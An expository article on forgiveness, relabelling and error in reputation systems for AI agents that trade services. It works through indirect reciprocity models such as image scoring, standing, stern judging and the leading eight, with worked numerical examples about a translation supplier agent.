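# Forgiveness and relabelling in reputation systems for AI agents

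## Reputation, labels and errors among agents that rarely meet twice

A reputation system is a shared record of past conduct, such as a credit file, seller ratings or village gossip, that strangers consult before they deal with one another. AI agents, programs that plan and act on behalf of a person or a firm, have begun to buy services from one another, and they need such records for the same reason people do. Every such record contains mistakes, so its designers have to decide how long a bad mark should last and what should clear it. Much of the theory comes from the study of indirect reciprocity, in which an agent cooperates by helping those known to have helped others.

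A small machinery firm's purchasing agent needs a parts catalogue translated overnight. It finds four supplier agents it has never dealt with. Three have clean records, but the cheapest has a bad rating because another buyer reported last week that a job never arrived. The report may be true, or the buyer's own software may have lost the file after it arrived. The purchasing agent cannot check, and the other suppliers charge only slightly more, so it hires one of them. The supplier with the bad rating loses far more if every later buyer does the same. It also rents computing time and buys glossaries from other agents, and those agents look up the same rating.

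Two partners who expect to meet again can cooperate without any record, because each knows the other can retaliate next time. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. In open agent markets, partners often don't meet again. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 66 million payments over x402, a protocol through which software pays for web services in digital dollars, usually about a cent at a time. They found that 51.1% of buyer–provider pairs shared only one payment. Of 136,646 buyers active over a 90-day window, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. Even a pair with many payments may effectively have met only once, since an agent can make hundreds of tiny payments within seconds.

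These figures are uncertain, and the 51.1% should probably be read as about half, with a wide margin of error. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 137 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them. About 85% went from a wallet to itself, round a closed loop, or between wallets in one linked cluster. Ramji and colleagues removed self-payments, but payments between linked wallets can pass that filter. An operator with thousands of throwaway wallets would raise the share of one-off pairs, while a script that pays the same address every minute would raise the repeat rate. Several agents may also share one wallet, so counting wallets does not give an exact count of agents.

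When agents share a record, third parties provide the discipline. An observer judges an agent's act, the judgement becomes a label, and the agent's next partner checks the label before deciding how to treat the agent. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) presents this as the mechanism for populations whose members rarely meet the same partner twice.

### Agent markets in 2026

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for Australia's industry department, list several agents already in use. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, and Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Most of the outward-facing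 agents they found in industry still do narrow jobs under strict guardrails, so the open market where agents deal with strangers is small. Where that market exists, agents' records contain little information. On Agentverse, a platform with a basic marketplace for agents, a search returns each agent's number of interactions and a single star rating, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026).

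Much more has been proposed than put into practice. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that a robust reputation system is critical to overcoming common market failures, because good standing would then be worth more than the immediate gain from deceit. They suggest building the record out of verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed certificates. A marketplace issues one to a seller as proof of its track record. The seller stores it, and a later buyer checks the signature and relies on the certificate only if it trusts the issuer. A seller has no reason to show an unflattering certificate, so buyers need another way to learn about bad conduct. Tomašev and colleagues would leave this to regulators, who could revoke credentials and expel agents that break the rules.

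*AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes a separate reputation for each type of task, so that a poor record in debugging does not affect an agent's standing in security audits. Reid and colleagues treat reputation as a guard against deceptive bargaining, provided agents keep a persistent identity. They add that a reputation system in an open environment must withstand Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many identities, and offset a tendency of language models to give praise more weight than criticism when they pass reputations on. They reported that no deployed system met either requirement as of August 2026.

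### The donation game

Theorists study the problem with a simple game. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) uses a version in which a donor and a recipient are drawn at random from a very large population each round. If the donor cooperates, it loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. If the donor defects, neither gains or loses anything.

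Suppose a donor gives up *c* = 1 to help and the recipient gains *b* = 3. Two agents that each help the other once both gain 2. If only one of them helps, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. In any single round the donor does better by not helping, but if no donor helps, everyone ends with 0.

For the translation supplier, *c* is the cost of doing the job properly and *b* is what the work is worth to the customer. The fit is loose, since real customers pay and many agents only ever sell, but the game captures the temptation to save *c* at the expense of someone who will not be back. A simple rule for direct reciprocity is that cooperation can survive if the chance of meeting the same partner again exceeds *c*/*b*, which is one in three in the example. The matching rule for indirect reciprocity keeps the threshold but replaces that chance with the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, so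 the two need not meet again.

### Rules for judging and rules for acting

A label is the reputation attached to an agent, in the simplest case good or bad. An assessment rule turns an observed act, and possibly its context, into a label. An action rule determines whether an agent cooperates, given the labels involved. An assessment rule and an action rule together make up a social norm. The most common action rule is to cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and an agent that follows it is called a discriminator.

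Theorists sort assessment rules into orders by how much information they use. The difference is clearest when an agent refuses to help a partner with a bad label, as when the glossary seller turns the translation supplier away.

| Order | What the judge considers | How the refusal can look |
|---|---|---|
| First | The act alone | Bad, like any other refusal |
| Second | The act and the partner's label | Good, because the partner's label can justify it |
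| Third | The act, the partner's label and the refuser's own earlier label | Good or bad, depending also on the refuser's own standing |

Image scoring, the best-known first-order rule, labels every cooperator good and every defector bad. Higher-order rules allow justified defection, in which refusing to help a bad agent does not count against the refuser. The four norms in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), which include image scoring, all label an agent good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing to. They differ only on acts toward bad recipients. Old mistakes also enter through judgments of these acts, because a judge who consults the recipient's label carries over any error in it.

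A norm is evolutionarily stable if a rare agent that acts differently earns less than those who follow it. Glynatsi and colleagues reduce this test to one quantity, the long-run advantage of holding a good label instead of a bad one. Under a second-order norm with discriminators, that advantage equals *b*, the benefit of receiving help once, because an agent with a good label receives, on average, one extra act of help before the next judgement replaces the label.

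A donor who meets a good recipient therefore weighs the cost *c* against the effect on its label. Suppose that judges assign the wrong label with probability *μ*. A helper then gets the good label with probability 1 − *μ*, and a refuser gets it by mistake with probability *μ*. Helping pays if

(1 − 2*μ*) *b* > *c*.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *μ* = 0.05, the left side is 2.7, a comfortable margin. The incentive disappears only when *μ* reaches one third. Universal defection is also stable, because a good label brings no benefit when nobody helps anybody. Stability means that a norm persists once a population has adopted it, but it doesn't explain how the population comes to adopt it.

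### Three kinds of error

Three kinds of error could explain the supplier's missing job. An implementation error occurs when an agent means to cooperate but fails, for example because its server runs out of disk space and never sends the translation. A perception error occurs when an observer takes an act for its opposite, for example when the file arrives but the buyer's software treats it as missing. An assessment error, the kind that *μ* measures, occurs when an act receives the opposite of the label that the rule prescribes, for example when the buyer reports a good delivery but the rating service stores a bad mark.

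A later buyer sees the same bad rating in all three cases, but the remedies differ. After the disk failure, the record is accurate because the supplier did not deliver, so the only remedy is forgiveness. After a misread delivery or a misfiled rating, the record is false, and somebody could in principle correct it.

Perception errors can also flatter. Glynatsi and colleagues model defections that pass for cooperation, on the ground that defectors have every reason to disguise what they did. If *ε* is the rate of such disguised defections and *μ*ₑ the rate of implementation errors, two of the best-known second-order norms are stable when

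*b*/*c* > 1 / [(1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *μ*ₑ)(1 − *ε*)].

With all three rates at 10%, the benefit has to exceed the cost by a factor of about 1.5, and with all three at 30%, by a factor of about 5. So the incentive to cooperate survives a moderate amount of error. But even if every agent follows the norm and the only errors are assessment errors at a rate of 5%, the same model has 5% of the population wrongly labelled bad at any moment.

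All of this assumes public assessment, in which all agents share one label for each agent. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, an observer judges the act and broadcasts the verdict to the group, so everyone holds the same verdict even if it is wrong. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own labels, and judges can disagree. For example, an observer who thinks well of the translation supplier will see a refusal as unprovoked even though the glossary seller saw it as justified.

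Whether public assessment is a reasonable assumption for agent markets depends on how they develop. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both one agent's trust in another and trust shared by a whole community. A marketplace with a single star rating comes close to public assessment, but one where agents keep their own notes or consult rival rating services does not. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that the classic models often assume centralised monitoring and so transfer poorly to decentralised systems.

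### Four ways a label can change

Under the norms that theorists have studied most closely, the supplier can regain its good label by cooperating with a good partner. In the donation game, every agent eventually gets the chance to do this, because donors are chosen at random regardless of their labels. But a real supplier with a bad rating may receive no orders, which leaves it no way to show that it now cooperates.

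The label can also expire. The ratings in *Anduin* count only payments from the last 90 days. That system records purchases and has no explicit bad marks, but a similar rule in a system with complaints would drop each complaint after 90 days, along with successes of the same age.

Somebody can correct the bad label as a mistake, for instance because the first buyer finds the file and withdraws the complaint. Letting the agent earn back a good label, or letting the bad one lapse, is forgiveness, which restores the good label without claiming that the bad one was wrong.

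Finally, the supplier's owner can escape the label by closing the account and registering under a new name, a practice known as whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses when this pays, treating reputation as capital that attracts business. At each point the agent can keep that capital and the income it brings, or cheat once on the business it currently holds and start again from a penalised position. The cheaper and faster the restart, the less reputation restrains the agent. A new name works as well for a cheat as for a supplier with an undeserved rating, and nobody can tell from the record which of them is using it.

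It is hard to decide how easily a label should change, because a longer-lasting bad label deters cheating more but also does more harm to honest agents who get it by mistake. Glynatsi and colleagues call a norm "sticky" when recovery from a bad label takes longer, and stickiness raises the value of a good label. If clearing a bad label takes four good acts on average instead of one, their formulas put that value at about 4*b* instead of *b* when errors are rare, or 12 instead of 3 in the example. A supplier tempted to skip a job and save 1 then risks losing 12, but an honest supplier also loses 12 whenever a judge makes a mistake. At an error rate of 5%, the honest supplier's expected loss per judged act rises from 0.15 to roughly 0.6, while an exchange of help earns each side only 2. A longer-lasting label also gives a cheat more reason to abandon its name, whereas an honest supplier that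 did the same would lose years of good history.

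## Why judging agents by their actions alone spreads mistakes

The simplest way to keep a reputation is to record what an agent did and ignore whom it was dealing with. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) defined the version of this rule that later work builds on. Every agent starts with an image score of 0, gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing. Receiving help leaves the score unchanged. Each agent's strategy is a threshold *k*, and the agent helps any partner whose score is at least *k*. Scores run from −5 to +5, so an agent with *k* = −5 helps everybody and an agent with *k* = +6 helps nobody. An agent with *k* = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

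The simulation had 100 agents and 125 random pairings per generation, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1 for each act of help. Agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Starting from a random mix of thresholds, agents with *k* = 0 made up almost the whole population by generation 150, and every other strategy had died out by generation 166. When one offspring in a thousand took up a random strategy, however, cooperation and defection alternated without end. Discriminators displaced defectors, but agents that helped everybody did just as well among discriminators, so their numbers could drift upward by chance. Once there were enough of them, defectors exploited them and spread again.

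Nowak and Sigmund also solved a simpler version in which an agent is either good or bad, depending only on its last act as donor. The *c*/*b* threshold for indirect reciprocity comes from this version. Neither version allows for errors.

### One accident, step by step

Suppose every agent is a discriminator, judges use the good/bad version, and the translation supplier's server runs out of disk space. The supplier fails to deliver, so the judges label it bad. It then asks the glossary seller for a word list. The glossary seller refuses, as a discriminator should, but the judges look only at the refusal and label the glossary seller bad as well. An agent that rents out computing time then refuses the glossary seller and also gets a bad label. Meanwhile, the supplier fills an order from a customer in good standing and recovers its good label, but bad labels are still spreading among agents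 that had no failure.

A discriminator earns a good label when it helps a good partner and a bad label when it refuses a bad one, so its new label copies its partner's. Labels therefore pass between agents at random, and each bad label produces one more bad label, on average, before its holder clears it. Without errors, the share of good labels stays the same.

Now let judges assign the wrong label with probability *μ*, and let *h* be the share of agents with good labels. A donor meets a good partner with probability *h*, helps, and gets a good label with probability 1 − *μ*. It meets a bad partner with probability 1 − *h*, refuses, and gets a good label only by mistake, with probability *μ*. If the share has stopped changing, then

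*h* = (1 − *μ*)*h* + *μ*(1 − *h*).

This simplifies to 2*μh* = *μ*, so *h* = 1/2 for any *μ* above zero. The general equation that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for public assessment gives the same answer. An error rate of one in a thousand leads to the same *h* as one in twenty, but takes longer to get there.

Implementation errors have a worse effect because they can stop intended help but never cause unintended help. If a donor that means to help fails with probability *e* and judges make no mistakes, a share *h* of good labels becomes (1 − *e*)*h* in the next round and keeps shrinking toward 0. In the table, every label starts good and each agent acts as donor once per round.

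| Rounds | Good labels, 5% assessment errors | Good labels, 5% implementation errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 56% | 36% |
| 50 | 50% | 8% |

Rare errors do this much damage because copying labels favours neither good nor bad, so even a low error rate eventually determines the share of each. With an assessment error rate of 0.1%, the share of good labels falls from 100% to 75%, halfway to its eventual level of 50%, in about 350 rounds, which is not long for automated agents. Norms that allow justified defection stop the copying the first time an agent refuses to help a partner labelled bad, so a 5% assessment error rate leaves only 5% of labels bad.

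Agents that help everybody also interrupt the spread of bad labels, since they don't pick one up from a bad partner. If they make up a fifth of the population and 5% of intended help fails, the share of good labels settles at about 79% instead of 0. But their unconditional help allows defectors to return.

### Refusing a bad partner costs the refuser

In 2001, Leimar and Hammerstein objected to image scoring because of incentives as well as errors. As Milinski (2016) explains in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a player who correctly refuses to help a partner with a low score lowers its own score, and may then go without help itself. Nowak and Sigmund had acknowledged this drawback in their original paper. It is hard to see why an agent that cares about its future income should pay attention to its partner's label at all.

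In the donation game under image scoring, an agent gains by helping when (1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*. The partner's label doesn't affect this condition because the judges ignore it. An agent therefore does best to help everybody when the condition holds and nobody otherwise, so discriminating by label is never the single best policy.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *μ* = 0.05 as before, the share of good labels in a population of discriminators settles at one half. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator then helps half the time and receives help half the time, so it gains 1 on average. A newcomer that helps everybody bears the full cost of 1 but has a good label 95% of the time, so it gains 1.85 on average, and unconditional helpers spread.

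Panchanathan and Boyd concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that indirect reciprocity cannot rest on image scoring once there are errors. Suzuki and Akiyama explain why in *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*. Discriminators hurt one another in response to accidental defections, while unconditional helpers keep their good labels and become more common. The helpers don't take over completely, because a rare discriminator among them benefits from sometimes withholding help while still receiving it. The two types settle into a mixture, but chance changes in their proportions allow defectors to spread and eventually replace both.

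Suzuki and Akiyama found an exception when agents interact in groups of three and a discriminator helps only if both partners have good labels. An unconditional helper then often shares a group with a discriminator that has a bad label, and loses much of its advantage because it is refused help due to that label. When 1% of intended help failed, a mixture of unconditional helpers and discriminators could survive disturbances if the cost of helping was below about 0.4 of the benefit. A population of discriminators alone could also resist invaders over a range of costs, but its members all ended up with bad labels and stopped cooperating, so stability alone does not show that a reputation system works.

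*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) presents the most general version of the objection. It evaluates 1,048,576 pairings of an action rule with an assessment rule, across every two-player dilemma in which mutual cooperation is best for the pair. Every pairing that was both highly stable and highly cooperative gave good labels to exactly those agents that acted as the action rule prescribed. Image scoring does not do this when a discriminator refuses to cooperate with a partner labelled bad, because the assessment rule gives the discriminator a bad label for a refusal that the action rule requires.

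### What an action-only score has in its favour

Milinski defends image scoring as a rule people can apply. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the refused partner deserved it. If that partner's bad label came from another refusal, the observer has to check that one too, and so on back through the record. One missing interaction can leave the observer unable to decide. A running score is less affected by gaps. Someone with a score of +15 remains well above zero if a few acts go unrecorded.

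The same slack protects against accidents. Nobody has a reason to refuse an agent whose score falls from +15 to +14, so no chain begins. *Evolutionary stability of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* reports that action-only scores leave ample room for stable cooperation if observers look at more than one past act. The effect on labels can be calculated for a simple rule that counts an agent as good if the record shows help in at least one of its last two acts as donor. With 5% assessment errors, more than 99% of discriminators hold good labels under this rule, compared with half under the one-act rule. But the two-act rule is too lenient, because an agent that cheats every second time would nearly always look good.

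An action-only score also needs enough witnesses. When Nowak and Sigmund let about ten random observers see each act, instead of everyone, cooperative strategies averaged 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### Whether people ask for the context

Experiments can test whether people actually use image scoring or whether it is only a convenient assumption in models. Wedekind and Milinski put Swiss students in eight groups of ten and let them give away 2 francs so that another player received 4. In seven of the eight groups, players who received money had a higher average score than those who did not. This shows that people reward past generosity, but not that they ignore context, because a player who also considered context would usually make the same choices.

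In 2001, Milinski and colleagues published a sharper test, which compared image scoring with standing, a norm that allows justified defection. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary players and one whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse every request. The ordinary players therefore had good reason to refuse this player. Over 16 rounds, later donors still punished those who did so almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. Players who had refused this player also compensated by refusing others less often, which would have been pointless if they had expected to be excused.

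Twelve of the groups saw the previous partner's record as well as the player's own, and this made no obvious difference. That comparison is weak evidence, though, because, as Milinski notes, all the players had watched every earlier interaction. The groups shown only the player's record could therefore have remembered the context.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews later results, which are mixed. Ule and colleagues offered players their partner's history for a small fee and found that, among conditional cooperators, those who relied on actions alone outnumbered those who also used context by about two to one. In an experiment by Swakman and colleagues, players also had to pay for context. They used it mainly to judge someone who had defected, and they cooperated more with those who had refused a bad partner. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels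 found in 2005 that cooperation was highest when donors could see both the partner's last act and the record of the person who received it.

In Tateishi and Imada's experiment, 604 Japanese participants rated donors from 0 to 100 in 16 scenarios. Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. Among donors who helped, the recipient's reputation changed the rating by only about 4 points. So participants considered the recipient's reputation mostly when judging refusals, which is where image scoring goes wrong. They rated refusing a bad recipient as roughly neutral, which is more lenient than image scoring but does not fully excuse the refusal.

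Excusing only some refusals of bad partners would largely halt the cascade. If refusing a bad partner earns a good label with probability *g*, and *μ* is the rate of assessment errors, the share of good labels settles at *g*/(*g* + *μ*). Under image scoring, *g* equals *μ*, so half of labels are good. If such refusals are instead judged "neutral", meaning an even chance of a good label, then with 5% assessment errors 91% of labels are good. The incentive to refuse bad partners is harder to restore. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, if helping a bad partner still counts as good, an agent does better by helping bad partners than by refusing them until *g* passes about 0.62.

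These ratings may also predict behaviour poorly. Participants in the same experiment said they were more willing to donate to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, the opposite of what their ratings imply. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. Their participants were also judging a game from outside and had less to remember than the players in the 2001 experiment, who had their own money at stake. The evidence suggests that people can use context when they are given it, but that many judge by the action alone when finding out more takes effort or money.

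### Star ratings and success rates

A search on Agentverse returns each agent's star rating and interaction count, which are action-only records in this sense. Neither records whom the agent was dealing with. A success rate has the same gap. If an agent completed 46 of 50 jobs, the four failures could be due to its own carelessness or to a customer that sent corrupted files.

How closely such a record follows the model depends on what a marketplace counts. If it publishes the share of orders that each seller accepts, the glossary seller lowers its own figure by turning away a badly rated customer, and the cascade can happen as the model describes. If ratings cover only completed sales, a refusal doesn't affect the seller's rating, so the mistake can't spread that way. It can still spread through the quality of the work. The translation supplier, unable to buy a glossary, delivers a worse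 translation, and the customer gives it one star for a fault that began with someone else's wrong report.

Averaging over many jobs provides the slack that Milinski values, but strict buyers can remove it. Suppose buyers consider only agents with a success rate of at least 98%. One failure in 40 jobs puts an agent at 97.5%, and to reach 98% again it needs ten successful jobs in a row from buyers who do not apply the filter.

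## How standing norms let an agent earn back a good label

Image scoring fails because judges blame the glossary seller for turning away the translation supplier. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) describes a remedy that the economist Robert Sugden suggested in 1986, twelve years before Nowak and Sigmund published their model. Judges should blame an agent for refusing help only if the partner it refused had a good label, so an agent that refuses a bad partner keeps its good "standing".

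Nowak and Sigmund thought standing was a good approximation of how indirect reciprocity works, but they modelled a simpler rule, image scoring. Interest in standing revived once theorists added errors to their models. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* that standing remains evolutionarily stable under the errors that make image scoring unstable.

### One accident under four norms

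The table compares image scoring with simple standing and stern judging, which are both built on Sugden's idea, and with a harsher norm called shunning. Each cell shows the label an agent receives for its act.

| Norm | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
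| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose the supplier's server fails again and a customer in good standing doesn't get its translation. The supplier gets a bad label under all four norms, and the glossary seller then refuses to serve it. Under simple standing and stern judging, the glossary seller keeps its good label, so the agent that rents out computing time continues to serve the glossary seller. The accident produces one bad label, which the supplier loses the next time it delivers to a good customer. Under image scoring and shunning, the glossary seller gets a bad label too, and the chain of refusals begins.

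Image scoring and shunning differ only when somebody helps a bad partner. Discriminators never help bad partners, so the two norms produce the same labels in a population of discriminators.

The long-run shares follow from the same kind of equation as before. Let *h* be the share of good labels and *μ* the rate of assessment errors. Under simple standing or stern judging, a discriminator earns a good label with probability 1 − *μ* whichever partner it meets:

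*h* = (1 − *μ*)*h* + (1 − *μ*)(1 − *h*) = 1 − *μ*.

Under shunning, as under image scoring, the second term is *μ*(1 − *h*), and *h*, the share of good labels, falls to 1/2. If the only errors are failures to deliver intended help, at a rate of 5%, *h* settles at about 95% under simple standing and stern judging, and falls toward 0 under shunning and image scoring.

Shunning fixes the incentive problem in image scoring. An agent that helps a bad partner loses *c* and still gets a bad label, so it does better to refuse. Shunning is evolutionarily stable in the running example (*b* = 3, *c* = 1, *μ* = 0.05) by the stability test of Glynatsi and colleagues. But donors help only half the time, and an agent gains an average of 1 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, compared with 1.9 under simple standing.

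A marketplace that publishes the share of orders each seller accepts could get much of the benefit of standing by not counting orders from badly rated customers. It would have to record each customer's rating when a seller refuses their order, since the rating may change later.

The fewer justified refusals judges excuse, the easier recovery has to be. Let *g* again be the chance that they excuse one, and let the recovery probability *ρ* be the chance that one cooperative act clears a bad label. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, derived a condition that reduces here to

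*g* + *ρ* > 1.

If errors are rare, nearly all labels return to good as long as agents clear bad labels faster than refusals create them. An agent with a bad label acts as donor about once for every time it needs help. When it acts as donor, it clears its own label with probability *ρ*. When it needs help, it is refused, and the refuser gets a bad label with probability 1 − *g*, where *g* is the probability that judges excuse a justified refusal. Bad labels therefore die out if *ρ* > 1 − *g*. Image scoring has *g* = 0 and *ρ* = 1, so the two sides are equal and it just misses this condition. If an agent needs two and a half good acts on average to clear its label (*ρ* = 0.4), judges have to excuse more than 60% of justified refusals.

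### The leading eight

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the norms in which the new label depends on the act and on the current labels of both agents. There are 256 such assessment rules and 16 action rules, which makes 4,096 combinations. They picked out eight norms, now known as the leading eight, under which nearly everyone cooperates when errors are rare and no agent gains by acting differently. Murase and Hilbe summarise what the eight have in common in four principles:

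- Maintenance of cooperation: a good agent helps a good partner and keeps its good label.
- Identification of defectors: an agent that refuses a good partner gets a bad label.
- Justified punishment: a good agent refuses a bad partner and keeps its good label.
- Apology and forgiveness: a bad agent helps a good partner and gets its good label back.

Image scoring and shunning satisfy all of these except justified punishment. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight that ignore the donor's own label.

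To regain a good label, an agent has to give up *c* to help somebody in good standing. The word "apology" is a little misleading, because a message of regret changes nothing. The help doesn't have to go to the customer the agent let down, who may never get the translation. One act of help is enough, even for an agent that has cheated a hundred times, because a two-valued label doesn't record the number of offences.

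An honest supplier meets this condition by serving the next good customer, which it would have done anyway. Its only loss is the help it went without while its label was bad. But a cheat has to provide the service it was trying to avoid.

Sigmund points out that the stability result shows that agents with a different action rule cannot spread, but doesn't cover agents that judge by a different assessment rule. This gap matters little when assessment is public, because a lone dissenter has no influence on the shared labels.

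### Why free restoration is dearer

Murase and Hilbe also found sixteen norms, the "secondary sixteen", under which a bad agent refuses to help its next good partner and still regains a good label. These norms are stable only if *b* > 2*c*, while the leading eight need *b* > *c* when errors are rare.

The extra *c* is what a cheat saves while earning back its good label. Suppose an agent refuses a good partner once and then follows the norm. It saves *c* by refusing, then misses on average one act of help, worth *b*, before its next turn as donor. Under the leading eight, it must then give up *c* to help a good partner, as it would have done with a good label. Under the secondary sixteen, it refuses again and saves a second *c*.

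| Norms | Saved by cheating once | Missed help | Net result if *b* = 3, *c* = 1 | Net result if *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading eight | *c* | *b* | −2 | −0.5 |
| Secondary sixteen | 2*c* | *b* | −1 | +0.5 |

The more lenient norms are also worse at limiting the damage from mistakes. A bad agent under the secondary sixteen goes without help and withholds it from others. With 5% assessment errors, donors help in about 90% of encounters, compared with about 95% under simple standing.

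An agent can restore its label without helping anyone, because what matters is the cost of restoration. Glynatsi and colleagues analyse norms under which a bad agent clears its label by paying *α* for a separate act of apology. The condition is then *b* > 2*c* − *α*, so the requirement is 2*c* when *α* = 0 and falls back to *c* when *α* = *c*. Unusually for an apology, the act also harms the partner who receives it, but the size of that harm does not enter the condition. If the result carries over to marketplaces, a registry could charge a fee to clear a bad rating. If the fee were well below the cost of an honest job, a cheat would still be better off paying it than doing the job.

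Restoring a good label without requiring help also becomes safer if it is slow. Murase and Hilbe consider a norm under which a bad agent that refuses a good partner regains its good label only with probability *p*. The agent then stays bad for 1/*p* turns on average and misses more help, so the requirement drops to *b* > (1 + *p*)*c*. However, an honest agent with a wrong label has to wait just as long, and under this norm it cannot shorten the wait by helping.

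Some other lenient norms correct mistakes faster. Murase and Hilbe let judges relabel the recipient as well as the donor, and found 2,944 stable, cooperative norms among 524,800. In some of them, a bad agent gets its good label back as soon as one partner has refused it. If all the kinds of error in their model are equally common, these norms produce 2.5 to 3 refusals per error, against 4 for the leading eight and 7 for the secondary sixteen. But they too need *b* > 2*c*, because a cheat can clear its label either by helping or by being refused, whichever comes first, and so escapes the refusal half the time. Murase and Hilbe see a trade-off between correcting errors quickly and deterring cheats, though the secondary sixteen do both badly.

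### Whether anyone may help a bad agent

The leading eight norms differ in how they label an agent in three cases: a good agent helps a bad partner, a bad agent helps a bad partner, and a bad agent refuses to help a bad partner. Each case has two possible labels, good or bad, which gives eight norms.

| Norm | Label for a good agent that helps a bad partner | How a bad agent can clear its label with a bad partner |
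|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | By helping |
| Consistent standing | Bad | By helping |
| Simple standing | Good | By helping or refusing |
| Fourth norm (no common name) | Good | By refusing |
| Fifth norm (no common name) | Bad | By helping or refusing |
| Stern judging | Bad | By refusing |
| Staying | Good | It cannot |
| Judging | Bad | It cannot |

Under all eight norms, a good agent should refuse a bad partner, so a second chance has to come from an agent with its own reason to break the rule. For example, the glossary seller may have seen server logs showing that the supplier's failure was an accident. Under simple standing, helping the supplier costs the glossary seller *c*, or 1 in the example, and doesn't affect its label. Under stern judging, the glossary seller also loses most of the value of a good label, so the total cost is *c* + (1 − 2*μ*)*b*, or 3.7. A private reason worth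 2 would therefore justify helping under simple standing but not under stern judging. The judges go by the shared label, even if the glossary seller is right about the accident.

The argument for strict norms is that they hold back agents that help everybody, because defectors can return when those agents spread. When 5% of labels are bad, an agent that helps everybody earns 0.05 less than a discriminator over one turn in each role under simple standing, but 0.185 less under stern judging, the stricter norm. Glynatsi and colleagues found that both norms become unstable at the same error rates, but agents that deviated from stern judging lost more on average. This may be why stern judging does so well in simulations.

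The best-known of these simulations is in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006). It had 64 tribes of 64 agents, with a single assessment rule in each tribe. Agents copied action rules that succeeded within their tribe. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the loser's assessment rule shifted toward the winner's. Pacheco and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times for each value of *b*, with assessment and implementation errors at 0.1%. Stern judging became the dominant norm under every form of conflict tested. They attribute this to the norm's clarity, since every encounter has one good move and one bad move, and a single good move restores a good label.

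This is decent evidence that stern judging does well when everyone shares the same labels, but its advantage over simple standing may be slight. Sigmund reports that when agents using the two norms share a population with perfect information, stern judging has a small edge if some agents help everybody or nobody. Otherwise, neither norm gains on the other. Stern judging also does much worse than simple standing once judges can disagree.

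### When only bad partners are left

When 5% of labels are bad, an agent with a bad label in the donation game meets a partner with a good label in 19 turns out of 20. In a real market, however, a supplier may be left with only badly rated customers. Whether it can regain a good label then depends on the last column of the table.

Standing and consistent standing work most sensibly when the supplier and the customer both have bad labels. The supplier regains its good label by doing an honest job for the customer. Two agents that both had accidents could clear their labels by working for each other, although two cheats could stage the same jobs. Under simple standing, the supplier recovers whether or not it does the work, so its new label is no evidence that it now delivers. Sigmund calls it odd that a bad agent should become good by refusing another bad agent. Under stern judging, the supplier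 recovers only if it turns the customer away.

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, proposed the staying norm, under which judges leave an agent's label unchanged if its partner is bad. This protects a good agent that refuses to help a bad one, but it gives a bad agent no credit for helping other bad agents. With 5% assessment errors, a bad agent needs about 1.1 turns as donor to recover if 95% of its partners are good, and about 7 if only 10% are. If none are, it can recover only when a judge makes a mistake, which takes 20 turns on average.

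Glynatsi and colleagues nevertheless found that, of the eight norms, staying tolerates the most error before becoming unstable. Under staying, an agent can't regain a good label through its dealings with bad partners, so a bad label lasts a little longer and a good one is worth more. The calculation assumes random pairing, so it leaves out a supplier stuck with bad customers, for whom staying is one of the worst of the eight.

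### Missing labels and costly punishment

So far we have assumed that every act is judged and that every donor knows its partner's label. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) relaxes these assumptions one at a time, with surprisingly different results.

If judges see only some acts and leave the label unchanged after the others, the conditions for cooperation stay exactly the same. If judges see one act in four, for example, a refusal is a quarter as likely to affect the agent's label, but each label lasts four times as long, so the two effects cancel. This result depends on agents staying long enough, because an agent that expects to leave soon has little reason to repair a bad label. That could be a serious problem in markets like x402, where few buyers return. The result also depends on public assessment, because judges who see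 different acts can give the same agent different labels.

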